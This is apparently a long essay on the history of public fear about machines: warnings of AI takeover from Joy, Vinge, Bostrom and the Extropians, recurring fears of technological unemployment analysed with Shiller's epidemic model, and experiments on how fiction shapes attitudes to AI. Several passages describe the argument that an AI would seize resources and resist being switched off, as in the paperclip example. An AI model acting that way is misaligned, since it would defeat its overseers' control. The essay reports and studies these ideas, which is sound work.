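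Joy had read Isaac Asimov's robot stories and watched *Star Trek* as a boy, and had always considered sentient robots science fiction. A conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 changed his mind. Joy then read a draft of Kurzweil's next book, which quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions until switching them off "would amount to suicide". If people did keep control, a small elite would own the machines and have no use for everyone else's labour. Joy began showing the passage to friends and watching their reactions when they discovered who had written it.

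The attention Joy's essay received shows how much it matters who gives a warning. Kurzweil (2000) replied that the warnings were not entirely new and had attracted attention because of Joy's credibility. Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, mentioned the "buzz" and an interview on CNN. The New York Times and the Washington Post also covered the essay.

Most of the lasting attention went to nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz counted 183 mentions of the word in popular print media in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They attribute the rise partly to Joy and partly to a new federal research programme, which started in 2000 with $270 million. Journalists could write about nanotechnology's budgets and laboratories. They had much less to write about with intelligent robots, and Joy admitted that in all his work on software he had never felt he was designing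 an intelligent machine.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous to pursue. Scientists replied that self-copying machines were impossible, or that nobody could stop the research anyway, and the scenario soon dropped out of most mainstream discussion. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect, though they admit they are speculating, that Joy's proposal provoked much of the hostility. In their view, stopping would be sensible if the danger were real, so scientists, who found stopping unthinkable, had to declare the danger impossible.

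The takeover argument also gave people little to act on, since Vinge had argued that no ban could hold. Even in 2015, Bostrom complained to an audience at the Royal Society that people thought the problem was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself, and both views left them no reason to work on it.

Yet people had proposed milder remedies long before. In 1960 Wiener advised checking a machine's goal, and in the early 2000s the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a framework for "Friendly AI", systems whose main goal would be to act for humanity's benefit. Few AI researchers took up either suggestion. In 2015 they were finally attracted by a proposal for more safety research, with grants to pay for it, which they could support without giving up any work.

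### Mailing lists, forums and small institutes

Fiction kept the idea familiar, and Vinge's readers continued to discuss the argument. *History of AI Risk Thought* credits Vinge with popularising the intelligence explosion and prompting more discussion of it on the Extropians' mailing list. The Extropians, a group founded in California, were technological optimists who hoped to abolish disease and death and wanted to use superintelligence to do it. Most of the people who preserved the warning were therefore enthusiastic about the machine, as Good had been.

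Bostrom joined the list in 1996, as a graduate student in London. Yudkowsky, another member, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Burden and colleagues explain that it was originally meant to build a safe superintelligence and only later turned to studying the dangers. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, a technology millionaire. That same year, Kurzweil published a bestseller predicting that people and machines would merge.

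Members of these groups also developed the argument. On forums and in working papers, they debated it, invented terms for its parts and found gaps. One gap was that Good never said what goals his machine would have. Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom argued that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve that goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine told to make paperclips, which turns the whole Earth into a factory and resists anyone who interferes. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, itself a product of this community, describes the ideas as growing and changing over decades as they passed from person to person.

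Khatchadourian suggests that once AI researchers had stopped talking about their field's original goal of building a mind, outsiders were freer to imagine what such a mind would do. But the outsiders wrote mainly for each other, and their enthusiasm for immortality gave sceptical scientists another reason to avoid the subject.

### Bostrom's book and the return of the argument

*Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a book about every kind of existential risk. The chapter kept growing until Bostrom moved it into its own file. Khatchadourian thinks the book contributed by applying the discipline of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life, rather than by being deeply original. Its central subject is the "control problem" of how to ensure that a superintelligence does what people want. Bostrom feared that solving this problem would take longer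 than building the machine.

An Oxford professor wrote the book, and Bill Gates soon recommended it. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk issued similar warnings, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered the book important. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in the journal Futures under the title *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another researcher compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

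Meanwhile the machines were improving through *deep learning*, a method in which many-layered networks of simple computing units learn patterns from large quantities of data. The basic idea was decades old, but from about 2010 larger data sets and cheap video-game processors made it work. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system didn't understand what it saw, but his prediction had failed.

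In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark brought AI researchers and people worried about takeover together in Puerto Rico. They discussed some of the same questions as at Asilomar, but this time the meeting produced an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk pledged $10 million for such work, and academics applied for the money.

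Academic interest was already growing, on a small scale, before either Bostrom's book or deep learning had public success. The book came too late to have caused the cluster of philosophy papers in 2012, and that year's deep learning results came too late to have caused Chalmers's article or the founding of the institutes.

The growth in safety research that followed is harder to explain, because the book and deep learning both came before it. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016 and assumes, without testing it, that deep learning was part of the cause. Burden and colleagues say that the book's publicity may have contributed.

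A rough comparison with earlier attempts suggests that publicity alone was not enough. Joy in 2000 and Kurzweil in 2005 were well known and widely read, but they had no recent AI breakthrough to point to, and neither drew AI researchers into lasting work on takeover. No one can know whether deep learning would have revived the argument without the book, but researchers who kept being surprised by their own machines would probably have come back to the question eventually.

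Even then, technical work lagged behind public attention. Six years after Bostrom's book, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

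## Why fear of job loss from machines fades and returns

Anyone who works for wages can imagine losing them to a machine, so the fear of technological unemployment has never needed a small group of believers to keep it alive. Newspapers and economists have taken up the fear repeatedly since 1811, usually under a new name, and dropped it each time until the current wave. Robert Shiller explains the pattern by comparing stories to infectious diseases. Other economists put more weight on the state of the job market.

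### Machine breakers and Ricardo's change of mind

Complaints about machines are older than the Luddites. In 1772 the writer Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see sawmills, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race". Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, quote Mortimer and argue that later generations have exaggerated how much the Luddite rioters of 1811 to 1816 feared replacement. In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers were angrier about low wages and working practices. In Lancashire, machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. The wool-croppers of Yorkshire fit the popular memory of the riots better, since they were well organised and clearly meant to slow mechanisation.

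David Ricardo had long believed that machines helped workers as well as owners. He reasoned that if a machine put stocking-makers out of work, the money that had paid them would still exist, and its owner would use it to employ people making something else. He withdrew this opinion in the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, published in 1821, and gave a worked example.

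An employer has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the employer sets half the workers to build a machine. At the end of that year he owns a machine and goods worth £7,500 each, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000 profit, only £5,500 remains for wages, and he must dismiss more than half his workers. From then on, the machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace the wages and give him the same profit, so he has no reason to change course.

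Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was not founded on "prejudice and error". But he added qualifications that people who cite him on machinery tend to forget. He argued that cheaper goods would let employers save more and eventually hire again. Most inventions, he wrote, arrive gradually and draw on new savings, which leaves the money for wages intact. He also warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of that country's workers.

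By the late nineteenth century, most economists outside the Marxist tradition had stopped discussing the "machinery question". Living standards had visibly risen, although slowly. Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that British wages grew by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. During those decades, factories destroyed the handloom weavers' trade. Workers may have kept worrying. In 1889 the American economist David Wells reported apprehension "among the masses" about their chances of employment, though he found little evidence to justify it.

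### A new disease

John Maynard Keynes first gave *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as a talk to several small societies in 1928, the year before the Wall Street crash, and expanded it in 1930. Britain had already had a decade of poor growth, but Keynes was struck by how fast industry was improving. American factories produced 40 per cent more per worker in 1925 than in 1919. Machines were only part of his explanation, because he also blamed the banking system for keeping interest rates too high.

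In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", Keynes called technological unemployment "a new disease" and, two sentences later, said it was temporary. The alarming part is easier to repeat, and Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old warnings about technology, quotes the line about the disease in its history of the 1930s but leaves out his statement that it was temporary.

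During the Great Depression, millions of people were out of work and wanted to know why. *Narrative Economics* (Shiller, 2019) reproduces Albert Einstein's 1933 argument that better machines had reduced the need for labour, so workers had less to spend, which deepened the slump. Some Americans called for a "science holiday", according to Perspectives Daily (2017). Economists disagreed. In 1935 Ewan Clague, later the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, expected industry to keep shedding workers faster than it could reabsorb them. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed a price system that prevented new jobs from forming.

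Some of the losses were real. In February 1940 the New York Times reported on cigar-making, which had employed 112,000 workers in 1921. By 1935 machines had displaced 44,000 hand rollers and created 17,000 jobs, mostly unskilled. The headline already called the dispute over such figures an "old argument", as the blog Conversable Economist points out. The same article quoted an official who doubted that factories could absorb the growing labour force. Within a few years factories were hiring on a huge scale to supply the war, and public interest in the argument faded.

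### Automation and the commission of 1964

The fear came back in the 1950s with the word "automation". President Eisenhower dismissed it in 1955, saying the same worry had troubled people for 150 years. In June 1957 David Morse, who ran the International Labour Organization, asked in the New York Times whether old jobs would start "disappearing faster than new ones are created". Keynes had defined the same problem as technological unemployment. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* pairs Morse's article with one the Times printed nearly sixty years later on the same question.

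American unemployment stayed high in the early 1960s and at one point reached 7 per cent. In 1963 Life magazine photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. Akst describes this picture and the debate around it in *Automation Anxiety*. McGee writes in *Confronting Automation* of an "automation panic" that gripped the press and the public.

The best-known text of the period was a memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March 1964. Its 26 signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. It described three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with machines that regulate themselves.

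The committee argued that cybernated industry can produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour, but that most people get an income only through a job. As machines take over, more people live on minimal benefits and cannot buy what the machines make. Other workers then lose their jobs because goods go unsold. The committee therefore wanted the government to separate income from work and guarantee everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right".

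As evidence, the committee reported that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960. The official count of the unemployed was 4 million, but the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 through its own efforts. The committee expected cybernation to reach service industries next, after which private employers might create no significant number of jobs.

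Conventional economists argued that a government can raise spending, and so employment, by ordinary means such as tax cuts. The committee acknowledged this argument in its memorandum and answered that such measures had failed in recent years. But the government had just begun cutting taxes. Unemployment fell from 5.0 per cent in August 1964 to 3.8 per cent in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014).

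The memorandum does not seem to have led to the national commission on automation that Johnson signed into law in August 1964. The committee's covering letter had already mentioned new commissions on automation as examples of tactics that would fall short, and the White House replied that the president had asked Congress for one.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had 14 members, only two of them economists, including Robert Solow of MIT. Thomas Watson of IBM, also a member, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The New York Review of Books said the commission's task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". By the time the commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), falling unemployment had already eased much of that fear. The chairman's introduction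 traces the fear to the persistent unemployment of 1954 to 1965 and remarks that people had since begun to worry about inflation.

The commission rejected the claim that technology caused a great deal of unemployment, but it accepted that machines displaced particular workers, often the least educated. Although it rejected the committee's forecast, it recommended a milder form of the committee's remedy, with a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could find no other work.

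Throughout the debate, people disagreed about whether human appetites have a limit. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought people would eventually have enough and demand for labour would then fall permanently. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, had predicted that the average American family would earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, early in the twenty-first century. Heilbroner extended the same growth to $224,000 and said spending would reach a ceiling long before then unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon answered that people, with a little warning, would find ways to spend the money "without vomiting". Simon's income forecast was much too high, but Akst judges that he was right about appetites.

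The fame of Robert Theobald, another signatory, rose and fell with the wave. Shiller found that after publishing a 1963 book calling for a guaranteed income, Theobald was briefly more famous than the leading economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson. Almost nobody remembers him now, though people still argue about a guaranteed income.

### The end of work, again

American unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in late 1982, far higher than in the 1960s. The New York Times warned readers that robots could take their jobs, but Akst recalls that the public in that era mostly blamed Japanese imports.

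The next widely read warning was *The End of Work* (1995) by the American writer Jeremy Rifkin, who compared new technology to a "deadly epidemic" spreading through the economy. Rifkin quoted a union leader's prediction that within thirty years 2 per cent of the world's labour force could produce all the goods anyone needed. American unemployment then fell to about 4 per cent by 2000, and billions of people were still working in 2025, when the thirty years ended.

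After the 2008 financial crisis, the fear centred on robots and driverless vehicles. The United States had lost 6.3 million manufacturing jobs between January 1990 and January 2010, a fall of 36 per cent. The labour economist David Autor attributed much of the unemployment to trade and thought that technology had mainly changed which jobs existed. Journalists repeated an estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation.

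Some prominent economists also changed their minds. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, recalled that at MIT in the 1970s the "smart people", such as Solow, dismissed technological unemployment, and the "stupid people" believed in it. He later decided that if the "stupid people" were right, the world would look a lot like the present.

In October 2017 the New Yorker's cover showed robots walking to work past a human beggar. Unemployment was about 4 per cent by then, so the fear had outlasted the slump that helped start it. Andrew Yang ran for president in 2020 on a promise of basic income, warning that machines would soon replace truck drivers. Then the pandemic put millions of people out of work for reasons unrelated to machines.

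### Office workers and the AI wave

The current wave of fear began in a strong job market, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. As the alarm spread, Pessimists Archive observed that the United States had just posted its best employment figures since the 1960s.

Most of the new warnings concerned office workers. Heilbroner had warned in 1965 that machines would take over the office skills of "sorting, filing, checking, calculating", but in 2023 office workers could try the machine themselves. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. People can check this forecast because it gives figures and a deadline, unlike Keynes's warning about the "disease" of technological unemployment.

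Later in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford examined payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. But that year researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no visible disruption in the mix of jobs across the American economy. Both findings could be right, because young people in a few occupations are too small a group to noticeably change a national total. Young programmers who couldn't find work could still tell others about it, whatever the national figures showed.

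In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, posted a 5,000-word essay on X, and Fortune reprinted it. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asks readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper looked odd. He thought AI had reached the same stage, when warnings seem overblown. He repeats Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and urges people to start using AI at work.

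Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening* had more than 20 million views within 24 hours and 65 million after about two days, according to the newsletter post *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Wikipedia's article of the same name as Shumer's piece gives a later total of over 80 million. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, read it as a rallying cry to people who don't follow AI, from an industry that rarely communicates in terms they understand. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed with Shumer that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the rest irresponsible.

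### Shiller's epidemic model

Shumer used an epidemic as a comparison for AI. Economists use epidemics to describe how stories like Shumer's spread. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, borrows a model that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927 to describe disease. It divides the population into three groups:

- S, the share of people whom the story has not yet reached
- I, the share who are spreading it
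- R, the share who have heard it and no longer spread it

Three equations describe how the shares change over time:

dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

The contagion rate, c, measures how readily a spreader wins over a new person. The removal rate, r, measures how quickly spreaders lose interest. New spreaders appear only when someone from I meets someone from S, so the equations multiply the two. The story grows as long as cS is greater than r. It stops growing when spreaders lose interest faster than they win over new people, even if the story is as good as ever and nobody has refuted it.

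Suppose c is 0.5 and r is 0.25 a week. An average spreader then stays interested for four weeks and, while almost everyone is a fresh listener, wins over two people. The story grows until S falls to r/c, which is 50 per cent. At that moment about 15 per cent of people are spreading it and 35 per cent have already stopped. It then declines but goes on reaching people as it does. The share it never reaches is the solution of

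S = e^(−(c/r)(1 − S)),

which is about 20 per cent.

The story can return unchanged only if S, the share of people receptive to it, rises above 50 per cent again. About 80 per cent of people are now in R, the group that is no longer receptive. If 2 per cent of that group leaves each year, because people forget the story or are replaced by young people who never heard it, R will take about 23 years to shrink to 50 per cent of the population. Until then, anyone who revives the story will find too few receptive listeners for it to spread.

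A more contagious version can spread right away. If its c is 1.5, it can grow whenever S is above about 17 per cent, and S is already 20 per cent. But if it appeals only to people whom the old version missed, about one person in 300 would be spreading it at its peak, and it would reach only another 7 per cent of the population. A large second wave requires a version that also wins back people who were tired of the old one, much as a new strain of influenza infects people who are immune to last year's.

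Shiller's own example of such a change is the Laffer curve, an argument that cutting very high tax rates can raise revenue. The economist Arthur Laffer is supposed to have drawn it on a napkin at a dinner in Washington in 1974. The curve didn't spread until 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published the story. Newspaper mentions then climbed to a peak in 1981. Adam Smith had already written about the general idea that taxes discourage work, and Laffer said he couldn't remember the dinner. Wanniski added the details of the restaurant, the powerful guests and the napkin, which apparently raised the contagion rate, c.

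The model assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else, whereas X can show one essay to millions of people at once. Shiller replies that modern media may simply raise c. The model also treats people who stop telling a story as if they no longer mattered. The statistician David Bartholomew objected that ceasing to spread an idea is different from forgetting it. For example, someone who stopped talking about robots in 1966 could still steer a child away from factory work in 1975.

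Shiller's model has the most trouble explaining the timing of job fear. When its equations include a constant flow of people from recovered (R) back to susceptible (S), each wave of the story is smaller than the last, and the share of people spreading it settles at a low, steady level, about one in 1,300 in the example. The alarm of the 1930s came roughly a century after Ricardo's chapter, but ChatGPT came only about five years after the New Yorker's robots. Fixed rates of contagion (c) and recovery (r) can hardly produce both gaps, so something must have changed those rates.

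### Slumps, machines and new words

People may become more receptive to warnings that machines will take jobs when work is scarce, when they can see a new machine in use, or when the warnings are worded in a new way.

| Period | Job market | Machines in the news | Words | Fear of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1811–1821 | Low wages in English textile districts | Textile machinery | "Machinery" | Strong |
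| 1930s | Mass unemployment | Cigar machines, tractors | "Technological unemployment" | Strong |
| 1957–1965 | US unemployment of 5 to 7% for much of the period | Automatic machine tools, computers | "Automation", "cybernation" | Strong |
| Early 1980s | US unemployment up to 10.8% | Factory robots | "Robots" | Weaker; many blamed imports |
| 1995 | US unemployment of about 5.6% | Office computers | "The end of work" | Moderate |
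| 2010s | High US unemployment, then about 4% | Robots, driverless vehicles | "Robots", "AI" | Strong, even after the recovery |
| 2023 | Best US employment figures since the 1960s | Chatbots | "Generative AI" | Strong |

Mokyr and colleagues argue that anxiety about technology has often appeared when economic growth was flagging. This fits the 1930s and the years after 2008, and it fits the end of the 1960s wave particularly well. Between 1964 and 1966 employers hired more people and public debate moved on, although nobody had withdrawn the Milwaukee-Matic or shown that computers were harmless. Scarce jobs make people look for something to blame, but they don't determine what people blame. The deep slump of the early 1980s produced less fear of machines than the milder one of the early 1960s, and the current wave of fear began with hardly any slump.

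Real technical change is the obvious explanation for the fear in 2023, but it explains the earlier dates less well. The 1966 commission calculated that output per hour had grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1947, compared with 2 per cent in the previous 35 years. If faster progress alone caused alarm, Americans should have been as worried in 1950 as in 1964. Computers also became far more capable and common between 1966 and 1995, while the fear mostly subsided. People may need to see what a machine can do before they worry about it. Few people ever saw a Milwaukee-Matic outside a magazine, whereas anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot to do part of their job.

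The new word "automation" may have made the story of machines taking jobs more contagious, as the napkin did for Laffer's curve. Or people may have had the same worry all along and only changed what they called it. If people who complained about "technological unemployment" in 1935 complained about "automation" in 1960, a historian who counts each phrase separately will see two waves where there was one continuous worry.

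Word-count curves can't show why the fear fades and returns, because each explanation predicts the same shape. Talk that spreads like an epidemic produces a hump, but so does a temporary slump, a machine that is new for a few years and then ordinary, or a fashionable word. The speed of the rise doesn't distinguish them either. If the contagion rate c and the recovery rate r in Shiller's model both double, the curve keeps its shape and runs twice as fast, so the model can describe an epidemic lasting days or decades. Anyone who chooses c and r after seeing the curve can fit almost any single hump.

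The counts also measure I only roughly at best, and they don't measure S or R, the two groups that determine whether the story can return. Shiller concedes that no controlled experiment has shown that changing stories cause booms and slumps, and that the economy may influence the stories instead. He also cites an encouraging test in which a version of the model with returning listeners fitted the popularity of internet jokes reasonably well. But those jokes were nonsense, so outside events gave people little reason to repeat them, whereas such events give people many reasons to talk about losing their jobs.

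Better evidence would come from asking the same people every year, in good and bad job markets, how much they worried about losing work to machines and where they had heard about the machines. If their worry rose before unemployment did, and rose most among people whose friends had passed the story on, Shiller's account would be much stronger. No such record exists for 1811, 1930 or 1964.

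## What fiction changes in the people who read and watch it

Shiller's equations model how many people a story reaches, but not how it affects them. Someone who watches *The Terminator* might come away with a new fear, a new mental picture of AI, or only the memory of an exciting film. Researchers have studied these effects using film clips, whole films, surveys and interviews. Most of them found that fiction had little effect on attitudes to machines, though it had a clearer effect on what people could picture.

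### How a story might persuade

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". Someone watching a woman run from a robot is wondering whether she will escape, and has less attention left for objections than someone reading an editorial about machine takeover. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), a paper by the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, gives this as one reason to take fiction seriously. Another is that people remember stories well.

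Memory could also affect beliefs directly. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and films supply vivid ones. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, a paper on technology such as implanted microchips, argues that each repetition of a familiar plot makes its images easier to recall, even for viewers who don't believe the plot. A film may therefore shape people's opinions of implants, even though few would say it had. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) similarly suggests that, for new technologies in general, fiction can change which developments people expect and how they weigh risks against benefits.

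A third possibility is that fiction helps people make sense of machines they have never encountered. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, argue that a humanlike robot is unsettling partly because it doesn't fit anything in ordinary life. A story can show what the robot does all day, who depends on it and how a person might live with it. If this is right, friendly or even neutral portrayals should make robots more acceptable, though a story about scientists punished for their arrogance might make them less so.

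Science fiction may also persuade less than other fiction. Appel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people read stories and then answered quiz questions about the real world. Readers used information from the stories, including false information, but relied on it less when the setting was fantastical. They seem to have been more careful about what they took from an invented world.

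### The killer-robots experiments

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets and found that calling them "killer robots" barely changed people's opinions. Half answered a question about "autonomous weapons", and the other half answered one about "killer robots". Nearly 40 per cent of Americans strongly opposed such weapons. Critics accuse campaigners for a ban of scaremongering when they use the name "killer robots", but Carpenter concluded in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva that Americans feared the weapons themselves and not the label.

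A reader of the post had the opposite worry, that a comic-book name would make the danger easier to dismiss. The survey showed no sign of this effect either.

Carpenter then ran a second experiment with Kevin Young, which they published in 2018 and summarised in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half got the list before the questions about weapons, as a reminder of science fiction, and half got it afterwards. Young and Carpenter again varied the name of the weapons. Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

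The exception was people who had seen a great deal of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and even more opposed if the list came first. The summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

The heavy viewers' greater opposition could have many causes, because nobody had assigned them to watch those films. The extra opposition after the reminder is better evidence of an effect, since who saw the list first was random. But heavy viewers were a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough small groups will eventually find a difference by chance.

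A list of titles also exposes people to very little fiction. Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, and only a few mentioned science fiction as a reason for fear. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections. This suggests that films were not the main cause of their views, but people don't always know where their opinions come from.

Pictures from films had little effect by themselves. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI in March 2020. They randomly assigned some to see a Terminator robot, the logo of the computer network that controls it, and Ultron, a villainous AI from the Marvel films. Others saw household assistants, real robots or no picture. The researchers also randomly assigned people to read that AI could solve many of the world's problems,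 that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements or neither.

Participants then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). The pictures alone made no clear difference. Of the sixteen combinations, support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read the warning. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the household assistants and read the hopeful statement, a difference of less than half a point. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from a picture without a written message.

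### A film about a friendly robot

Appel and colleagues used much longer fiction, randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank*, which 29 students saw, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The students found the two films almost equally absorbing. They answered questions straight after the film and again about 16 days later. None of them answered the questions beforehand, so the experiment compares two groups and cannot show how any one student changed.

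Students who had watched the robot film scored a full point higher on a five-point scale of how clearly they felt they understood robots that help elderly people. Part of this result is unsurprising, because one question was whether they could name chores that such a robot could do, and they had just watched an 89-minute film that showed one at work. But the gap was still 0.97 of a point two weeks later.

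Their willingness to use a robot, however, was only 0.16 of a point higher than the other group's, and 0.12 higher after two weeks. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. With so few students, the first figure is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about a third of a point lower to two thirds of a point higher. The film may therefore have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

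Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect, which they calculated in three steps:

1. The robot film raised the clarity score by 1.00.
2. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 of a point more agreement that such robots fitted the student's own principles.
3. Each extra point of that agreement went with 0.79 of a point more willingness to use one.

Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.30. But only the films were randomly assigned, so only the first step shows cause and effect. The other two are correlations, and a student who already liked robots might have scored highly on all three measures. The researchers suggest that the total effect was smaller than 0.30 because some people, once they have a clear idea of a robot carer, may decide they don't want one.

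A short story had a more direct effect in an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Martina Mara and Markus Appel. People who read a story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. Together, the experiments show that fiction can make robots more familiar and perhaps more acceptable. Neither used a frightening story, so they don't show how a tale of robot rebellion would affect people.

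### Dystopias and rebellion

The strongest evidence that fiction changes opinions comes from stories about bad governments. In three experiments, Jones and Paris had people read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which oppressed people rebel against a cruel elite, and watch scenes from the film. A comparison group got no story. The first experiment had 272 adults, some of whom got the similar series *Divergent* instead, and the other two had over 700 students in total. Everyone then rated how justified various actions against an unjust government would be, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

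These are the average ratings for *The Hunger Games* and the comparison group across all three experiments, with the differences calculated before rounding:

| Action | *The Hunger Games* | No story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 | −1 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 | +6 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 | +7 |

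The story made people more willing to justify violence, though their average ratings stayed well below the midpoint. Jones and Paris tested only for increases, which makes it easier for a result to count as significant, but the result for armed rebellion is strong enough to pass a stricter test.

They also checked whether violent images alone could explain the change. In the second experiment, some students watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no political message, and showed no significant increase. In the third, some read and watched real news about the 2013 and 2014 protests in Thailand. The fiction group rated violent protest 7 points higher than the news group did, but only 5 points higher than the group with no story. The 5-point gap could be due to chance, so the third experiment adds less support than the first two.

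In Good Authority, Jones and Paris stress that such a story by itself is very unlikely to lead people to break things. They also found no sign that it lowered trust in politicians, although many people expect dark fiction to do so.

In Jones and Paris's study, *The Hunger Games* changed what people thought it was right to do under a tyranny, but the ratings don't show whether they thought a tyranny had become more likely. Similarly, a film about machine takeover might make its audience readier to approve of destroying a dangerous computer without making them expect to meet one. Jones and Paris did not test stories about machines, and their participants answered soon after reading and watching.

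### Who chooses to watch

Surveys can cover years of viewing, which experiments cannot, but the people surveyed chose their own films. The University of Delaware reported that 67 per cent of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't watch it. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* similarly reported, in preliminary findings, that people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots. *WALL-E*, *Moon* and *Bicentennial Man* seemed to contribute most.

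Someone who already loves gadgets is more likely to see a robot film, and would probably have liked AI without it. Audiences for science fiction may also differ from other people in age, sex, education or income, some of which are associated with opinions about AI. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured, so viewers' favorable opinions of AI don't show that the films won them over, or even that the films did no harm.

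A survey that questions the same people twice reduces this problem, because it shows whether viewers' opinions change differently from other people's. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used answers from the 1,936 Americans in the picture experiment and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later. The Delaware figures apparently come from the same survey. After the researchers allowed for education, income, politics, interest in technology news and other differences, watching science fiction was not clearly linked to support for AI in the spring and did not predict how that support changed by the autumn.

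In the first round, people also said what came to mind when they thought about AI, most commonly robots. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people named *The Terminator* or its computer network. Those who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else.

The researchers did find a link in some groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support was 2.89 on the same 0-to-4 scale for regular science fiction viewers, compared with 2.30 for those who rarely watched it. But among regular viewers, predicted support was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology, compared with 2.65 for those who never did.

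Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which presented AI as progress more often than as a danger, encouraged fans to discount the frightening plots. Conversation may have had the opposite effect if people preferred to talk about those plots. The researchers had predicted the link with news but had left open the direction of the link with conversation, so they explained the conversation result only after seeing it. The combinations of fiction with news and with conversation together accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's later opinions.

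### Pictures of the future

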